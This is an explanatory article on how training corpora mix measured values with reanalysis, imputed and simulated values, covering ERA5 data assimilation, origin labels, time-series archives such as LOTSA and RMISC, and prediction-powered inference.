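# Distinguishing Observed from Model-Derived Data in Training Corpora

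## Measured, assimilated and imputed values

Many training corpora, the large collections of data from which machine-learning models learn, contain values that nobody measured. In a hypothetical example, a thermometer at a weather station reads 24 °C at noon, but ERA5, the record of past weather on which most AI weather models train, gives 21.4 °C for the same place and hour. The values differ because the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 by running a weather model and then correcting its forecasts only part of the way toward the readings.

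The thermometer's 24 °C is an *observed value*, a number or statement taken from an instrument, a respondent or a direct record with no processing beyond routine calibration. The 21.4 °C is a *model-derived value*, one that a model produced in whole or in part. Forecasts, simulations, interpolations and statistical estimates of missing survey answers are also model-derived. In a dataset column, such numbers look exactly like measurements, and people often use them that way. A model trained on that column may then learn the errors of the model that filled it. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the values were produced.

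### Combining a forecast with a reading

ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a long gridded record of past weather made by running one fixed system over old observations. Weather services estimate the current state of the atmosphere every day, and each estimate is called an analysis. But they keep improving their software, and each improvement can put a false jump into the archive. A reanalysis avoids this by keeping both the forecast model and the assimilation software "frozen" for the whole period, as the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) describes it. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) calls the results "maps without gaps". ERA5's maps go back to 1940 on a grid of about 30 km.

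The observations can't be held constant, though. ERA5 took in about 0.75 million of them a day in 1979 and around 24 million a day by 2019, according to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026), which compares ERA5 with an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. So the model has to supply more of the record in the early decades than in the later ones.

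*Data assimilation* combines a forecast with observations. It starts from a *background forecast*, a short forecast that the weather model makes from the previous analysis. The system compares this forecast with the new readings, corrects it, and starts the next short forecast from the corrected version. Fowler (2026), in *Building blocks of Data assimilation*, writes the result as a first guess plus an update. In the noon example, suppose the background forecast for the station is 20 °C and the reading is 24 °C, a difference of 4 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). The system must then calculate how much of that difference to correct.

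The answer depends on how wrong each number usually is. For air temperature at 2 metres, the usual height of a weather thermometer, ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* lists a typical error of 1.5 K for the background and 2 K for the observation, and Christensen and colleagues give the same figures for ERA5. Call the weight on the observation *w*. If the two errors are independent and neither source leans hot or cold on average, the blend has an error variance of (1 − w)² × 1.5² + w² × 2². The weight that makes this smallest is

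w = 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36

and the analysis is

20 + 0.36 × (24 − 20) = 21.44 °C.

Substituting w = 0.36 into the variance gives 1.44 K², so the expected error is 1.2 K. This is smaller than the error of either the forecast or the reading alone, which is why weather services combine the two.

The 2 K error covers more than the thermometer's own inaccuracy, which can be much smaller. *Reanalyses and Observations* (Parker, 2016) mentions thermometers accurate to ±0.15 °C. As Christensen and colleagues explain, an analysis represents average conditions over a whole grid box, while a station measures one spot, which may be a valley floor or a sunny slope. The 24 °C reading can be correct for that spot and still be a poor guide to the average over a square 30 km across. The analysis value of 21.44 °C is therefore partly an estimate of a different quantity, and anyone who uses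 it in place of the thermometer reading should expect a mismatch even when the system works as intended.

The 1.2 K figure also holds only if the assumption about bias is true. Suppose the background forecast is 1 K too cold every day at noon. The observation removes 36% of that error, leaving 0.64 K in the analysis. Averaging a thousand noon analyses would nearly eliminate the random errors but leave the 0.64 K bias. ECMWF tells users that the forecast model in ERA5 has a cold bias in the lower atmosphere over most of the globe, and that the analysis corrects it "at least partially".

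Nobody can measure the background error directly, because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere. Fowler reviews the substitutes, a common one being to compare two forecasts for the same moment, for example one started 30 hours earlier and one started 6 hours earlier, and treat the difference as a sample of forecast error. This can be unreliable in poorly observed regions, where the two forecasts hardly differ because few readings have come in. A small difference may then be mistaken for a small error where the forecast has been checked least. The 2-metre temperature scheme is cruder and uses a background error of 1.5 K for every land point on Earth.

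The scheme also rejects any reading that differs from the forecast by more than 7.5 K, which is three times the typical difference (√6.25 = 2.5 K) expected if the assumed errors are right. With the forecast at 20 °C, a thermometer reading of 27 °C would raise the analysis to 22.52 °C, but a reading of 28 °C would have no effect, and ERA5 would record 20 °C if no other station were near. The rule is meant to catch faulty reports and mostly does, although a cluster of Ethiopian stations has shown that some faulty reports can fall within the limit.

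All of this is for one station, but the real scheme uses up to 50 around each grid point. If several are close together and their errors are independent, their combined weight rises to 0.53 for two stations and 0.85 for ten. A value in the dataset can therefore be mostly measurement while the one in the next row is mostly forecast.

### Where there is no reading

A forecast that is too cold at the station is probably too cold in the next town as well. The scheme models this by assuming that background errors at two places *r* kilometres apart have a correlation of exp(−½ (r/300)²), reduced further if the places differ in height. A correction at the station therefore also changes the values around it, by less as distance increases. Here is the noon example again, with a background of 20 °C everywhere, level ground and no other stations.

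| Distance from the station | Correlation | Correction | Value in the record | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.00 | +1.44 K | 21.44 °C | 1.20 K |
| 150 km | 0.88 | +1.27 K | 21.27 °C | 1.27 K |
| 300 km | 0.61 | +0.87 K | 20.87 °C | 1.40 K |
| 600 km | 0.14 | +0.19 K | 20.19 °C | 1.50 K |
| 1,000 km | 0.00 | +0.01 K | 20.01 °C | 1.50 K |

Past 1,000 km the scheme stops looking for stations, and the value in the record is the forecast. Over the sea ERA5 doesn't even try. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, state that the system sets all corrections to 2-metre temperature there to zero, so that the analysis equals the first guess. For most of the planet's surface, then, the "analysed" air temperature at 2 metres is a short forecast. (ECMWF's current forecasting system has moved these readings into its main assimilation, as ECMWF's *Assimilation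 of 2m temperature* describes, but ERA5 keeps the older scheme.)

The rest of the atmosphere goes through a bigger version of the same calculation. Fowler gives the typical sizes: around 10⁸ model values to update and around 10⁶ observations to update them with, or roughly a hundred unknowns for each reading. The update has the same form as before,

x_a = x_b + K (y − h(x_b))

where x_b is the list of all background values, y is the list of observations, and h converts model values into whatever the instruments would have recorded. The matrix K plays the part of the 0.36. It contains the assumed correlations between errors at different places, and also between different variables. Air pressure and wind are physically linked, for instance, so a single pressure reading changes the wind values around it, and the record acquires a corrected wind where nobody measured any wind. ERA5's method for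 the upper air, 4D-Var, looks for the evolution of the atmosphere over a 12-hour window that best fits both the background and every observation in the window. With one number and one reading, that search ends at 21.44 °C again.

ECMWF puts the overall influence of current observations on the analysis in its operational forecasting system at 15%, and that of the background forecast at 85%. The same sentence appears in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* from 2020, so the figures may be out of date, and they do not describe ERA5 itself. The background forecast started from an earlier analysis that had already absorbed earlier observations, so the 85% is not simply invention. The model carries information from those observations forward in time and downwind, so the analysis at an isolated station can benefit from what a balloon measured upwind the day before. However, that information has passed through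 the model's equations and is subject to any errors in them.

Some variables, most importantly rainfall, are never updated directly. An analysis describes the atmosphere at one moment, but rain accumulates over an interval, so the forecast model has to run for a while and add up the water that falls from its simulated clouds. Total precipitation in ERA5 is therefore model output, and ECMWF lists it as available only from the forecasts, which start at 06 and 18 UTC each day. Observations still affect it indirectly, because they shape the temperature, wind and humidity from which the forecast starts, and ERA5 also assimilates some combined radar and rain-gauge data. But no step compares the finished hourly rainfall total with a gauge and corrects it.

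Mixing analysed and forecast values can produce inconsistencies. ERA5's hourly temperature is an analysed value, while its hourly *maximum* temperature is a forecast value. Because the forecasts have a cold bias, the temperature on the hour can be higher than the maximum for that hour, so ECMWF recommends calculating daily extremes from the analysed series. Some reanalysis producers classify their variables by how strongly observations constrain them, which at least warns users that such inconsistencies are possible.

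### Filling the gaps in a table

Outside weather science, model-derived values usually come from *imputation*, which means filling in a missing value with an estimate based on other data. Statistical agencies do this because people skip survey questions, shops close and countries fail to report. Leaving the gaps unfilled can bias the results, because the people who skip a question are rarely a random sample.

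Suppose a survey asks a worker for her hourly wage every quarter. She reports 20 euros in the first quarter, skips the question in the second and reports 22 in the third. Analysts can fill in the missing wage in several ways.

- **Carrying the last value forward** gives 20. The method assumes that nothing has changed since the last report. If she got her raise in the second quarter, the dataset dates it one quarter late.
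- **Interpolation** gives 21, halfway between the neighbouring reports. It assumes smooth change, which suits temperature over an afternoon better than it suits wages, where raises tend to come in steps.
- **Hot deck** imputation borrows an answer from a similar respondent. The agency finds someone with the same occupation, age group and region who did answer, and copies that person's 24. (The name comes from the deck of punched cards that a computer was processing at the time.)
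- **Regression** predicts the wage from an equation that the agency fits to the people who answered. If the equation is 6 euros plus 1 for each year of schooling and 0.25 for each year of experience, then 14 years of school and 12 of work give 23.

All four numbers, which range from 20 to 24, are plausible, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Each is also a small model of wages, even the first, which most people wouldn't think of as a model.

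Hot deck imputation is hard to classify as observed or model-derived. The 24 is a real wage that someone else reported, and the model is the assumption that it can stand in for hers. If the agency matches on occupation but ignores union membership, the imputed values will understate the wage gap between union members and others, because some members will be assigned nonmembers' wages and vice versa. Regression predictions all lie exactly on the fitted line, so the imputed wages vary less than real ones do. Agencies can add a random error to each prediction to restore the spread, or fill the gap several times with different draws so that users can see how uncertain the guess is.

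Imputation and data assimilation need different kinds of label. Imputation normally leaves reported values alone and fills only the empty cells, so a yes-or-no flag can distinguish the two kinds of cell. Data assimilation changes the value even where a good reading exists, as when the thermometer's 24 °C became 21.44 °C. A yes-or-no flag can't describe that change. The label would need something like the weight given to the reading, which was 0.36 here and 0.85 elsewhere, and even that would be a simplification for the upper air.

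### How much inference a measurement contains

Observed values can depend on models too. A rain gauge catches too little in a strong wind, so meteorologists correct the reading with an equation for how the catch decreases as wind speed increases. They often calculate relative humidity from the air pressure and the readings of two thermometers, one of them wet. Parker uses both cases to argue that measuring generally involves a model of the instrument and of whatever interferes with it. Even taking a thermometer reading at face value is an inference, though a very safe one.

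Satellite temperatures are further from direct observation than thermometer readings are. The instrument may count photons, which calibration converts into radiance, the intensity of radiation at some wavelength. Estimating the air temperature at 5 km then requires working out which atmosphere would have produced that radiance. Many different atmospheres could have, so the calculation needs prior information about which ones are likely. The result, called a *retrieval*, therefore contains a prior estimate, as an analysis does, even though it may look like a thermometer reading. Gridded maps that interpolate between stations are further still from direct observation, followed by reanalyses and then forecasts.

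"Observed" and "model-derived" are the ends of a scale, and where to divide it is partly a matter of convention. For training data, it is sensible to divide it after routine calibration, because up to that point a reading's error comes mainly from the instrument and its surroundings. After that, the value also depends on someone's prior assumptions about the world, and the same assumptions affect thousands of values at once.

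### Parker's question and a reply

Researchers routinely call reanalysis data "observations" and use it as such, but other scientists warn against this. Parker, a philosopher, considered four possible reasons for the warning.

One proposed difference is that reanalysis involves inference and observation does not. She rejects this outright, for the reasons above. Another is that reanalysis relies on forecasts. This is a real difference, since the wind correction for a rain gauge uses the wind during the same rainfall, whereas a forecast calculates the present from the past. But she sees nothing wrong with that in itself, because what matters is accuracy, and an equation that connects two moments can be as accurate as one that relates quantities at a single moment.

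Her third candidate difference is that a reanalysis has to solve an *ill-posed* problem. The observations alone fit many possible atmospheres, so choosing one takes extra information, which an ordinary measurement seldom needs. But if the extra information is good, the result will be good too. Climate scientists also face nearly the same problem when they build gridded temperature datasets, such as NASA's GISTEMP, from station records. They solve it by interpolating, sometimes from distant stations, and the datasets are still generally accepted as observational.

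The remaining answer, which Parker accepts, is that people often understand the errors of a reanalysis less well than those of an instrument. A manufacturer can test a thermometer against a reference standard and state how far off it is likely to be. No reference standard exists for the whole atmosphere, and Parker points out that if one did, hardly anyone would need a reanalysis. The observations that went into the product can't serve as an independent check on it. Holding some of them back for testing means either building a poorer product or testing a different one from the one people will use. Independent checks are sometimes possible. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which covers 1871 to 2011, comes with error ranges, and its makers compared its land temperatures with thermometer records they had kept out of it. The two agreed rather well, but the differences were still somewhat larger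 than the stated ranges allowed.

Parker does not treat this as a rule. Reanalysis surface temperatures are probably quite accurate in regions with many stations, and many instrument readings lack a decent error estimate. Whether a number is an observation is therefore not enough by itself to determine how far to trust it.

Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017), in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations*, replied that this makes the kinds of data sound too much alike. They agree with Parker on almost everything, but in practice, they argue, it isn't useful to treat the differences as only a matter of degree. They keep measurements, retrievals and analyses apart, and offer a comparison with dinosaurs. A measurement is a fossil. A retrieval is a museum skeleton in which curators have reconstructed some of the bones. An analysis is a computer animation, based partly on fossils and partly on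 simulated physics. (They still count retrievals as observations, which puts their cut further along the scale than routine calibration.)

Their main complaint is about scale. Each instrument and grid filters the atmosphere differently, and the mismatch, which they call *representativeness error*, often exceeds all other errors combined. The thermometer's 2 K is an example. The mismatch also affects readings, so at the scale of a grid box an analysis should have smaller errors than the readings that went into it. They are also wary of Parker's proposal to publish uncertainty estimates with the data, because someone checking a climate model and someone choosing a site for a wind farm need different things from the same wind field, and one error figure could mislead either of them.

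ERA5, which appeared after this exchange, includes an uncertainty estimate from ten parallel runs with slightly different observations and model physics. This partly meets Parker's request. But the runs mainly capture random error, as Christensen and colleagues note, and the spread between them won't reveal a bias common to all ten.

Parker's test of how well people know the error seems right for someone using a reanalysis value once, for a known purpose. The reply has more force when a machine-learning model trains on millions of values. Random errors in a training set tend to cancel, but the errors that worry Hoffman and colleagues form patterns across the map because they come from the same forecast model and the same coarse grid. One of their examples is the polar low, a small, hurricane-like storm of high northern latitudes. Studies they cite found that reanalyses contained only about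 half of the polar lows that observers had recorded, and that the smaller storms in particular were missing. Training on more years of the same record would not correct this omission.

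## Which labels of origin reach a training corpus

Data producers usually know which of their numbers came from instruments and which came from a model, and many publish this as an *origin label*, a flag, code or field that accompanies the value. A learner can use the label only if every step between the producer's archive and the training file preserves it. Few labels remain after people select columns, change grids and merge datasets.

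### Labels on weather data

The simplest scheme comes from the NCEP/NCAR reanalysis, an early global reanalysis from two US centres. Kalnay and colleagues published it in 1996 and gave every output variable a letter showing how strongly observations constrain it.

| Class | What determines the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mainly observations | Upper-air temperature and wind |
| B | Observations, but also the model, very strongly | Humidity, temperature near the surface |
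| C | The model, which observations influence only indirectly | Rainfall, clouds, surface heat fluxes |
| D | Fixed climatological values | Land-sea mask |

Each variable gets one letter for the whole planet and the whole period, so near-surface temperature is rated B both in Germany and in the middle of the Pacific. In ERA5, 2-metre temperature over the sea is an uncorrected short forecast, so that variable would merit a B on land and something closer to a C at sea. Still, a newcomer could learn from even a crude letter that reanalysis rainfall is not a set of gauge readings.

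ERA5 gives users a numerical label, the spread between its ten parallel runs. It varies by place, time and variable, so it can show that a value from a region with few stations is less certain than one from a region with many, such as Germany. But the spread comes on a coarser grid than the main record and only every three hours, so anyone who wants one for every hourly value has to interpolate, which makes the label itself partly an estimate.

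### Labels in official statistics

Statistical agencies label individual cells. SDMX, the standard that Eurostat, the International Monetary Fund and many national offices use to exchange data, provides a one-letter status code for each observation. The code A marks a normal value, E an estimate, F a forecast and P a provisional figure. The code I marks a value that the receiving agency imputed to fill a gap. Other codes explain why a value is missing. An observation without a code counts as normal, so an estimate is treated as a normal value if the sender forgets its code.

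US household surveys use *allocation flags* ("allocation" is the Census Bureau's word for imputation). In the American Community Survey's public files, the wage column has a companion column that contains 1 if the bureau filled in the wage and 0 if it did not. The Current Population Survey, the monthly source of the unemployment rate, has more detailed flags. They distinguish a blank from a "don't know" and from a refusal, and show whether the replacement used the person's own earlier answers. This detail is useful, because people who refuse to state their wages may differ from people who don't know them. (What imputation does to wage estimates is a subject for later.)

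The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also publishes imputation rates for the consumer price index. BLS's *Imputation* distinguishes two ways of replacing a price that its staff could not collect. *Home cell* imputation uses collected prices for the same item in the same area, while *carry forward* imputation repeats last month's price. A rate indicates roughly how much of the index rests on estimates, but it doesn't identify the estimated prices, and a model trained on the published index receives only one number a month.

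Cell-level labels are easy to lose because they sit beside the value. Suppose an analyst turns a long-format SDMX file into a matrix with a row for each country and a column for each year. Each cell holds only one number, so the analyst has to build a second matrix to keep the status codes. Many forecasting programs are designed to take only the matrix of values.

### What weather modellers kept

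Rasp and colleagues similarly reduced ERA5 for WeatherBench, a 2020 benchmark for AI weather forecasting, by putting it onto coarser grids and leaving out its uncertainty estimates. A temperature from open ocean then appeared as reliable as one from a region with thousands of stations.

McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences*, report that AI developers who work without domain scientists are often unaware of ERA5's limitations and treat it as "a singular source of truth". This is the impression of eight researchers, most of whom work in the field, and they don't count how many developers do this. They also call ERA5 outstanding for training and have used it for much of their own work, so they aren't hostile to the dataset.

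Some developers document the origin of their data. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which describes the weather model Aurora, has an appendix that sorts the model's datasets into analyses, reanalyses, forecasts, reforecasts (forecasts run later for past dates) and climate simulations, and explains how each type uses observations. But it classifies only whole datasets, so it doesn't separate ERA5's analysed temperature from its forecast rainfall.

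That difference between variables is central to Abel, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning*, an essay in the April issue of the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. They want to reserve the word "reanalysis" for datasets that explicitly blend observations with a model through data assimilation, and they argue that a growing group of "reanalysis adjacent" datasets has appeared. Their definition would exclude a detailed regional simulation that takes its boundary conditions from ERA5 but assimilates no observations of its own.

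Abel and colleagues argue that when someone describes a dataset imprecisely, information about how it was made is lost. A user from another field then takes model output for something close to measurement, trains a flawed machine-learning model on it, and tests that model against the same kind of data. The resulting score doesn't realistically measure the model's performance against observations. As remedies, they propose a return to variable classes, better documentation of the uncertainty in each variable, and more openness about data in general.

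The time-series archives below readily support the early steps of this argument, but the claim that the resulting models are flawed needs evidence from comparisons with independent observations. The remedy also has a weakness, because a single class per variable would hide the differences between places and decades that matter a great deal in ERA5. Combining classes with a local uncertainty estimate would work better than using either alone.

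### Counting the time-series archives

The loss of origin labels is easiest to measure in the archives used to train *time-series foundation models*. Developers train such a model on a huge mixture of series, from electricity meter readings to web traffic, so that it can forecast a new series without further training.

*Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LOTSA, a public archive of 27.6 billion values. ERA5 supplies 2.15 billion of these, and CMIP6, an international collection of climate-model simulations, supplies another 1.97 billion. These simulations follow the statistics of the climate but don't track actual weather, so a simulated storm on 3 March 2005 need not correspond to a real one. The largest component, Buildings-900K, supplies 15.7 billion values of energy use in simulated buildings. ERA5, CMIP6 and Buildings-900K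 together make up 72% of LOTSA.

Even this understates the weather and climate share, because a time step is one observation in LOTSA's main count, however many variables it contains. ERA5 has 45 variables and CMIP6 has 53. If each variable is counted separately, ERA5 has about 97 billion values and CMIP6 about 105 billion, out of a total that Woo and colleagues put at 231 billion.

*RMISC* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer archive of 142 billion values as a "real-world" alternative to synthetic data. Its largest dataset is WeatherBench, with 43.8 billion values. The archive includes a further 0.5 billion from ERA5, 9.5 billion from CMIP6, 15.7 billion from the simulated buildings, and 37.7 billion from Behavior-1k, a robotics benchmark whose household tasks take place in a simulator.

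| Archive and counting method | Total | ERA5 (including WeatherBench) | CMIP6 | Other simulations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTSA, by time step | 27.6 bn | 2.1 bn | 2.0 bn | 15.7 bn | 72% |
| LOTSA, by variable | 231 bn | 97 bn | 105 bn | 15.7 bn | 94% |
| RMISC, by variable | 142 bn | 44 bn | 9.5 bn | 53 bn | 75% |

So at least three quarters of the "real-world" archive is model-derived. Sun and colleagues themselves list simulation among the ways of making synthetic data. Their experiments found that adding RMISC to a mixture of single-variable real series and synthetic series reduced forecast error by about 4.5% on average. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that measurements beat synthetic data. The comparison is closer to one between physical simulations, reanalysis and some measurements on one side and simple statistical generators on the other. (For two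 of the four models they tested, the synthetic data did better than RMISC when each was used alone: Chronos-2 and, in most cases, GTT.)

The domain totals for Time-300B, the corpus Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled in *Time-MoE*, give an upper limit on its model-derived data. The "Nature" domain holds 280 billion of the 309 billion data points, or 90.5%. Some of these may be measured, but Shi and colleagues single out three model-derived datasets, WeatherBench, CMIP6 and ERA5, as so large that they needed down-sampling to keep the archive balanced. Simulated buildings add another 15 billion data points.

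Training shares differ from archive shares because Woo and colleagues cap the weight of each sub-dataset at 0.1% of the archive and then rescale the weights to add up to one. If each row in their tables is one sub-dataset, then ERA5, CMIP6 and the simulated buildings each get about 3.6% of the draws, or about 11% together. They introduced the cap because of an imbalance between domains and frequencies, but it also reduces the model-derived share.

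None of these archives has a field that records whether the data were observed or model-derived. LOTSA's tables give each dataset's domain, frequency, and number of series, variables and observations. Its text mentions that Buildings-900K is simulated, but the tables list it under "Energy" with data from real meters. RMISC also has a metadata file for each dataset, which records its original source, licence, citation, domain, frequency and target variables. Someone who knows the subject can follow the citation and work out what the data are, but the model in training receives only a window of numbers, without the citation.

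Later projects reuse the same material. *FlowState* (2025) draws on the pretraining collection of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark, and its table lists the same observation counts for ERA5, CMIP6 and Buildings-900K as LOTSA's. *EIDOS* (2026) counts 23 billion points from the GIFT-Eval collection as "real-world" data in a one-to-one mixture with synthetic series. The review *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) warns that the mixtures developers report "need not distinguish simulated or synthetic series embedded within public collections".

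According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), about 75% of the two trillion data points used to train the forecasting model Toto are private records of computer system performance from the monitoring company Datadog. *Pythia* (2026) also uses nonpublic data, which it labels "Industrial" without disclosing the sources, so outsiders can't count how much came from each one.

### Filters that work without labels

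Without an origin field, developers sometimes try to recognise bad values from patterns in the data. Shi and colleagues split a series wherever a value is missing, instead of filling the gap with an average. They also look for gaps that someone else has already filled. Their program slides a window along the series and measures how often neighbouring values are identical and how often consecutive steps are equal. It discards the window if either rate exceeds 0.2.

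This filter catches a price that an agency carried forward for months, as well as a straight-line interpolation. It will miss a regression estimate that varies from month to month, and it will miss ERA5, whose values change plausibly from hour to hour. It can also throw out good measurements. A rain gauge in a dry month correctly records zero every day, and the filter would treat those readings as padding.

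*Kairos* (2025) ranks its real-world datasets in five tiers by predictability and samples the more predictable ones more often, because erratic series can harm training. Simulated series have no sensor faults and are often smoother than measured ones, so this rule may favour model-derived data. This is a guess based on how the rule works, and checking it would require origin labels.

### How modellers treat missing values

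In ordinary tables, the modeller often does the imputing and so could easily record where it happened. *To impute or not to impute* (Chen and Cummings, 2025) surveyed 70 people with machine-learning experience: 32 graduate students, 20 faculty members and 18 people in industry. Chen and Cummings recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and advertised a general survey of machine-learning practice to avoid attracting mainly people interested in missing data.

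Participants described in their own words what they would do with a table of 100 columns and 10,000 rows. In the first scenario, ten columns were each missing 10% of their values, and in the second, thirty columns were each missing 30%. Some participants named several methods.

| Method | 10 columns, 10% missing | 30 columns, 30% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple imputation, such as the column average | 50% | 37% |
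| Model-based or multiple imputation | 23% | 36% |
| Deleting rows | 21% | 6% |
| Deleting columns | 9% | 23% |

Simple imputation is safe only if the gaps are random, which they rarely are. Yet 36 of the 70 participants proposed it in at least one scenario without mentioning a check on why values were missing, and 80% of participants never mentioned looking into the reasons or patterns. Of the six who said they fully understood the three standard kinds of missingness (completely random, dependent on other recorded variables, or dependent on the missing value itself or something unrecorded), only one mentioned checking which kind applied. In the harder scenario, three participants thought the data might be too poor to train on or to use for anything critical.

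The sample is small, and a short answer to a hypothetical question may leave out steps that a careful person would take at work. But published papers show a similar pattern. Chen and Cummings cite a review of 152 studies that used machine learning for clinical prediction. Of these, 56 reported nothing about missing data, and only seven gave possible reasons why data were missing.

The *missing-indicator method* is a simple way to keep the label. It adds a yes-or-no column showing which values the modeller filled in. Chen and Cummings describe it in their background section, but they asked about familiarity with four other treatments. The modeller may not know that imputation has happened. For example, one setting of XGBoost, a popular machine-learning library, makes the software treat every missing value as zero.

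### The case for dropping labels

Developers had good reasons to want clean, complete data. A typical weather network takes in a full map of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, with the same variables in the same grid cells every time. Observations are less regular, because satellites fail and are replaced, and balloons go up from scattered sites. *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023) gives ERA5's consistency over decades as the reason for training on it, since raw observations are sparse and vary in quality. That consistency made a generation of AI weather models possible, and ECMWF is now producing ERA5's successor, ERA6.

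Until recently, the alternative of using observations directly was also difficult. In *Release of the NOAA-NASA Observational Archive for Reanalysis in an AI-friendly Format*, Frolov, Knezha and colleagues describe observations held on deep tape storage in a binary format from the late 1980s that ordinary data tools can't read. They converted a large part of this record, which starts in 1979, into a modern format. The wider archive includes lists of periods when a satellite sensor performed badly, which shows that observed values need labels too.

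Labels also have drawbacks. An indicator for every column can double the width of a table and make it easier for a model to fit noise. A spread for every ERA5 value would double the size of an already large dataset. Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* that nobody can prepare a dataset for every possible later use.

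These arguments support filling gaps and keeping labels short, but they don't justify discarding the record of which values were filled. Weigel and colleagues make this distinction in their 25 criteria for AI-ready data. Producers may impute missing values if they declare the method, or leave them missing, and should document which data are raw and which are derived. They criticise an earlier checklist for asking whether all gaps have been filled, since a researcher who wants to build an imputation method needs the gaps. Declaring origin for a whole dataset or variable takes little space. LOTSA would need one extra column in its tables to separate simulated buildings from metered ones, and a class letter for each of its 45 ERA5 variables would add 45 characters.

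## What a learner can infer when origin is hidden or known

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average noon temperature of a region. The analyst has readings from 100 thermometers at random places and a weather model's values for 10,000 other random places. In both sets, temperatures vary across places with a variance of 1 °C². The thermometers are right on average, but the model is 0.2 °C too warm everywhere. How close an estimate can get to the true average depends on whether the analyst knows which numbers came from the model, and on what else the analyst knows about them.

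### Pooling and weighting

If the origin labels are gone, the obvious thing to do is average all 10,100 numbers. About 99% of them came from the model, so the result is nearly 0.2 °C too warm. The usual score for an estimate is its mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance:

(10,000/10,100)² × 0.2² + 1/10,100 = 0.0392 + 0.0001 = 0.0393

The hundred readings alone would have given an error of 1/100 = 0.010, so adding the 10,000 values made the error four times as large. More model-derived values wouldn't help, because they shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Pooling reduces the error here only if the model's bias is below about 0.1 °C.

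With labels, the analyst can average the two groups separately and put a weight *w* on the model-derived mean and 1 − *w* on the observed one. Call the observed variance s² and the number of readings n, the model-derived variance t² and the number of values m, and the bias b. The mean squared error is then

(1 − w)² s²/n + w² (b² + t²/m)

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

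w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + b² + t²/m) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.20

With that weight the error is 0.008, slightly lower than with the readings alone. The data assimilation example used the same rule, weighting each source in inverse proportion to its expected squared error, which gave the thermometer a weight of 0.36. By this rule, the 10,000 model-derived values together count as much as about 25 thermometers.

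The formula depends on the bias b, which the analyst has to estimate. An analyst who believes the bias is 0.1 °C will choose a weight of 0.50 and get an error of 0.0125, which is worse than ignoring the model. One who believes it is 0.4 °C will choose a weight of 0.06 and get an error of 0.0090, so overestimating the bias does less harm than underestimating it.

The analyst can estimate the bias from the difference between the two group means, with a standard error of 0.1 °C. But subtracting that difference from the model-derived mean gives back the mean of the readings, so the result is no better than using the readings alone. To improve on the readings, the analyst needs either outside knowledge of the bias or a more precise comparison.

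### Correcting with an anchor sample

A sharper comparison is possible if the weather model also gives a value for each thermometer's location. The hundred locations then form an *anchor sample*, a set of cases with both an observed and a model-derived value. Survey statisticians had long used simpler forms of this idea, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a general method for data filled in by a machine-learning model.

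To estimate a mean, the learner first averages the model's values over the 10,000 places. The learner then subtracts the model's value from the reading at each of the hundred anchor places, averages these gaps, and adds the result to the first average. The average gap is −0.2 °C in expectation, which cancels the model's bias. This works for a bias of any size, and the learner doesn't need to know the size beforehand.

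The gain in precision comes from the pairing. A hilltop is cold in the model as well as in reality, so subtracting one value from the other removes most of the variation between places. If the gaps have a variance of 0.25, the error is

0.25/100 + 1/10,000 = 0.0026

| Method | What it requires | Mean squared error | Readings needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | Nothing | 0.039 | 25 |
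| Observed values only | Labels | 0.010 | 100 |
| Best fixed weight | Labels and the size of the bias | 0.008 | 125 |
| Prediction-powered mean | Labels and model values at the anchor places | 0.0026 | 385 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on datasets where they knew the right answer. The method needed 316 laboratory-checked cases to show that a certain chemical modification of proteins is more common in their disordered regions, while an analysis without predictions needed 799. It needed 189 human classifications instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. The savings were smaller elsewhere, such as 764 instead of 900 in a study of gene expression. They also computed intervals by treating predictions as measurements, and those intervals missed the true value in every application.

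Poor predictions can make the basic method worse than using no predictions. In the example, this happens when the gaps vary about as much as the temperatures. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that useless predictions have no effect. With a factor of about 0.87, the error in the example would fall a bit further, to 0.0024.

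The correction also requires the predictions to be independent of the anchor sample used to make it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A reanalysis usually breaks this condition because it has already assimilated the station readings. In the earlier example, assimilation cut a 1 K cold bias to 0.64 K at the station but left it unchanged a thousand kilometres away. A correction based on that station would therefore remove only 64% of the bias at the distant places.

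The anchor cases must also resemble the others. In medical records they often don't, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*. Doctors order a blood test for long-term sugar levels mainly when they suspect diabetes, so patients with high values are more likely to have one on file. In the US research database used in the paper, 96% of the participants in one analysis had a white blood cell count, a routine test, but only 26% in another had a test for C-reactive protein, which doctors order when they suspect inflammation. In simulations comparing nine methods, prediction-based methods could produce too many false associations when the chance of being tested depended on the unseen result, even in some settings where dropping the untested patients was still valid.

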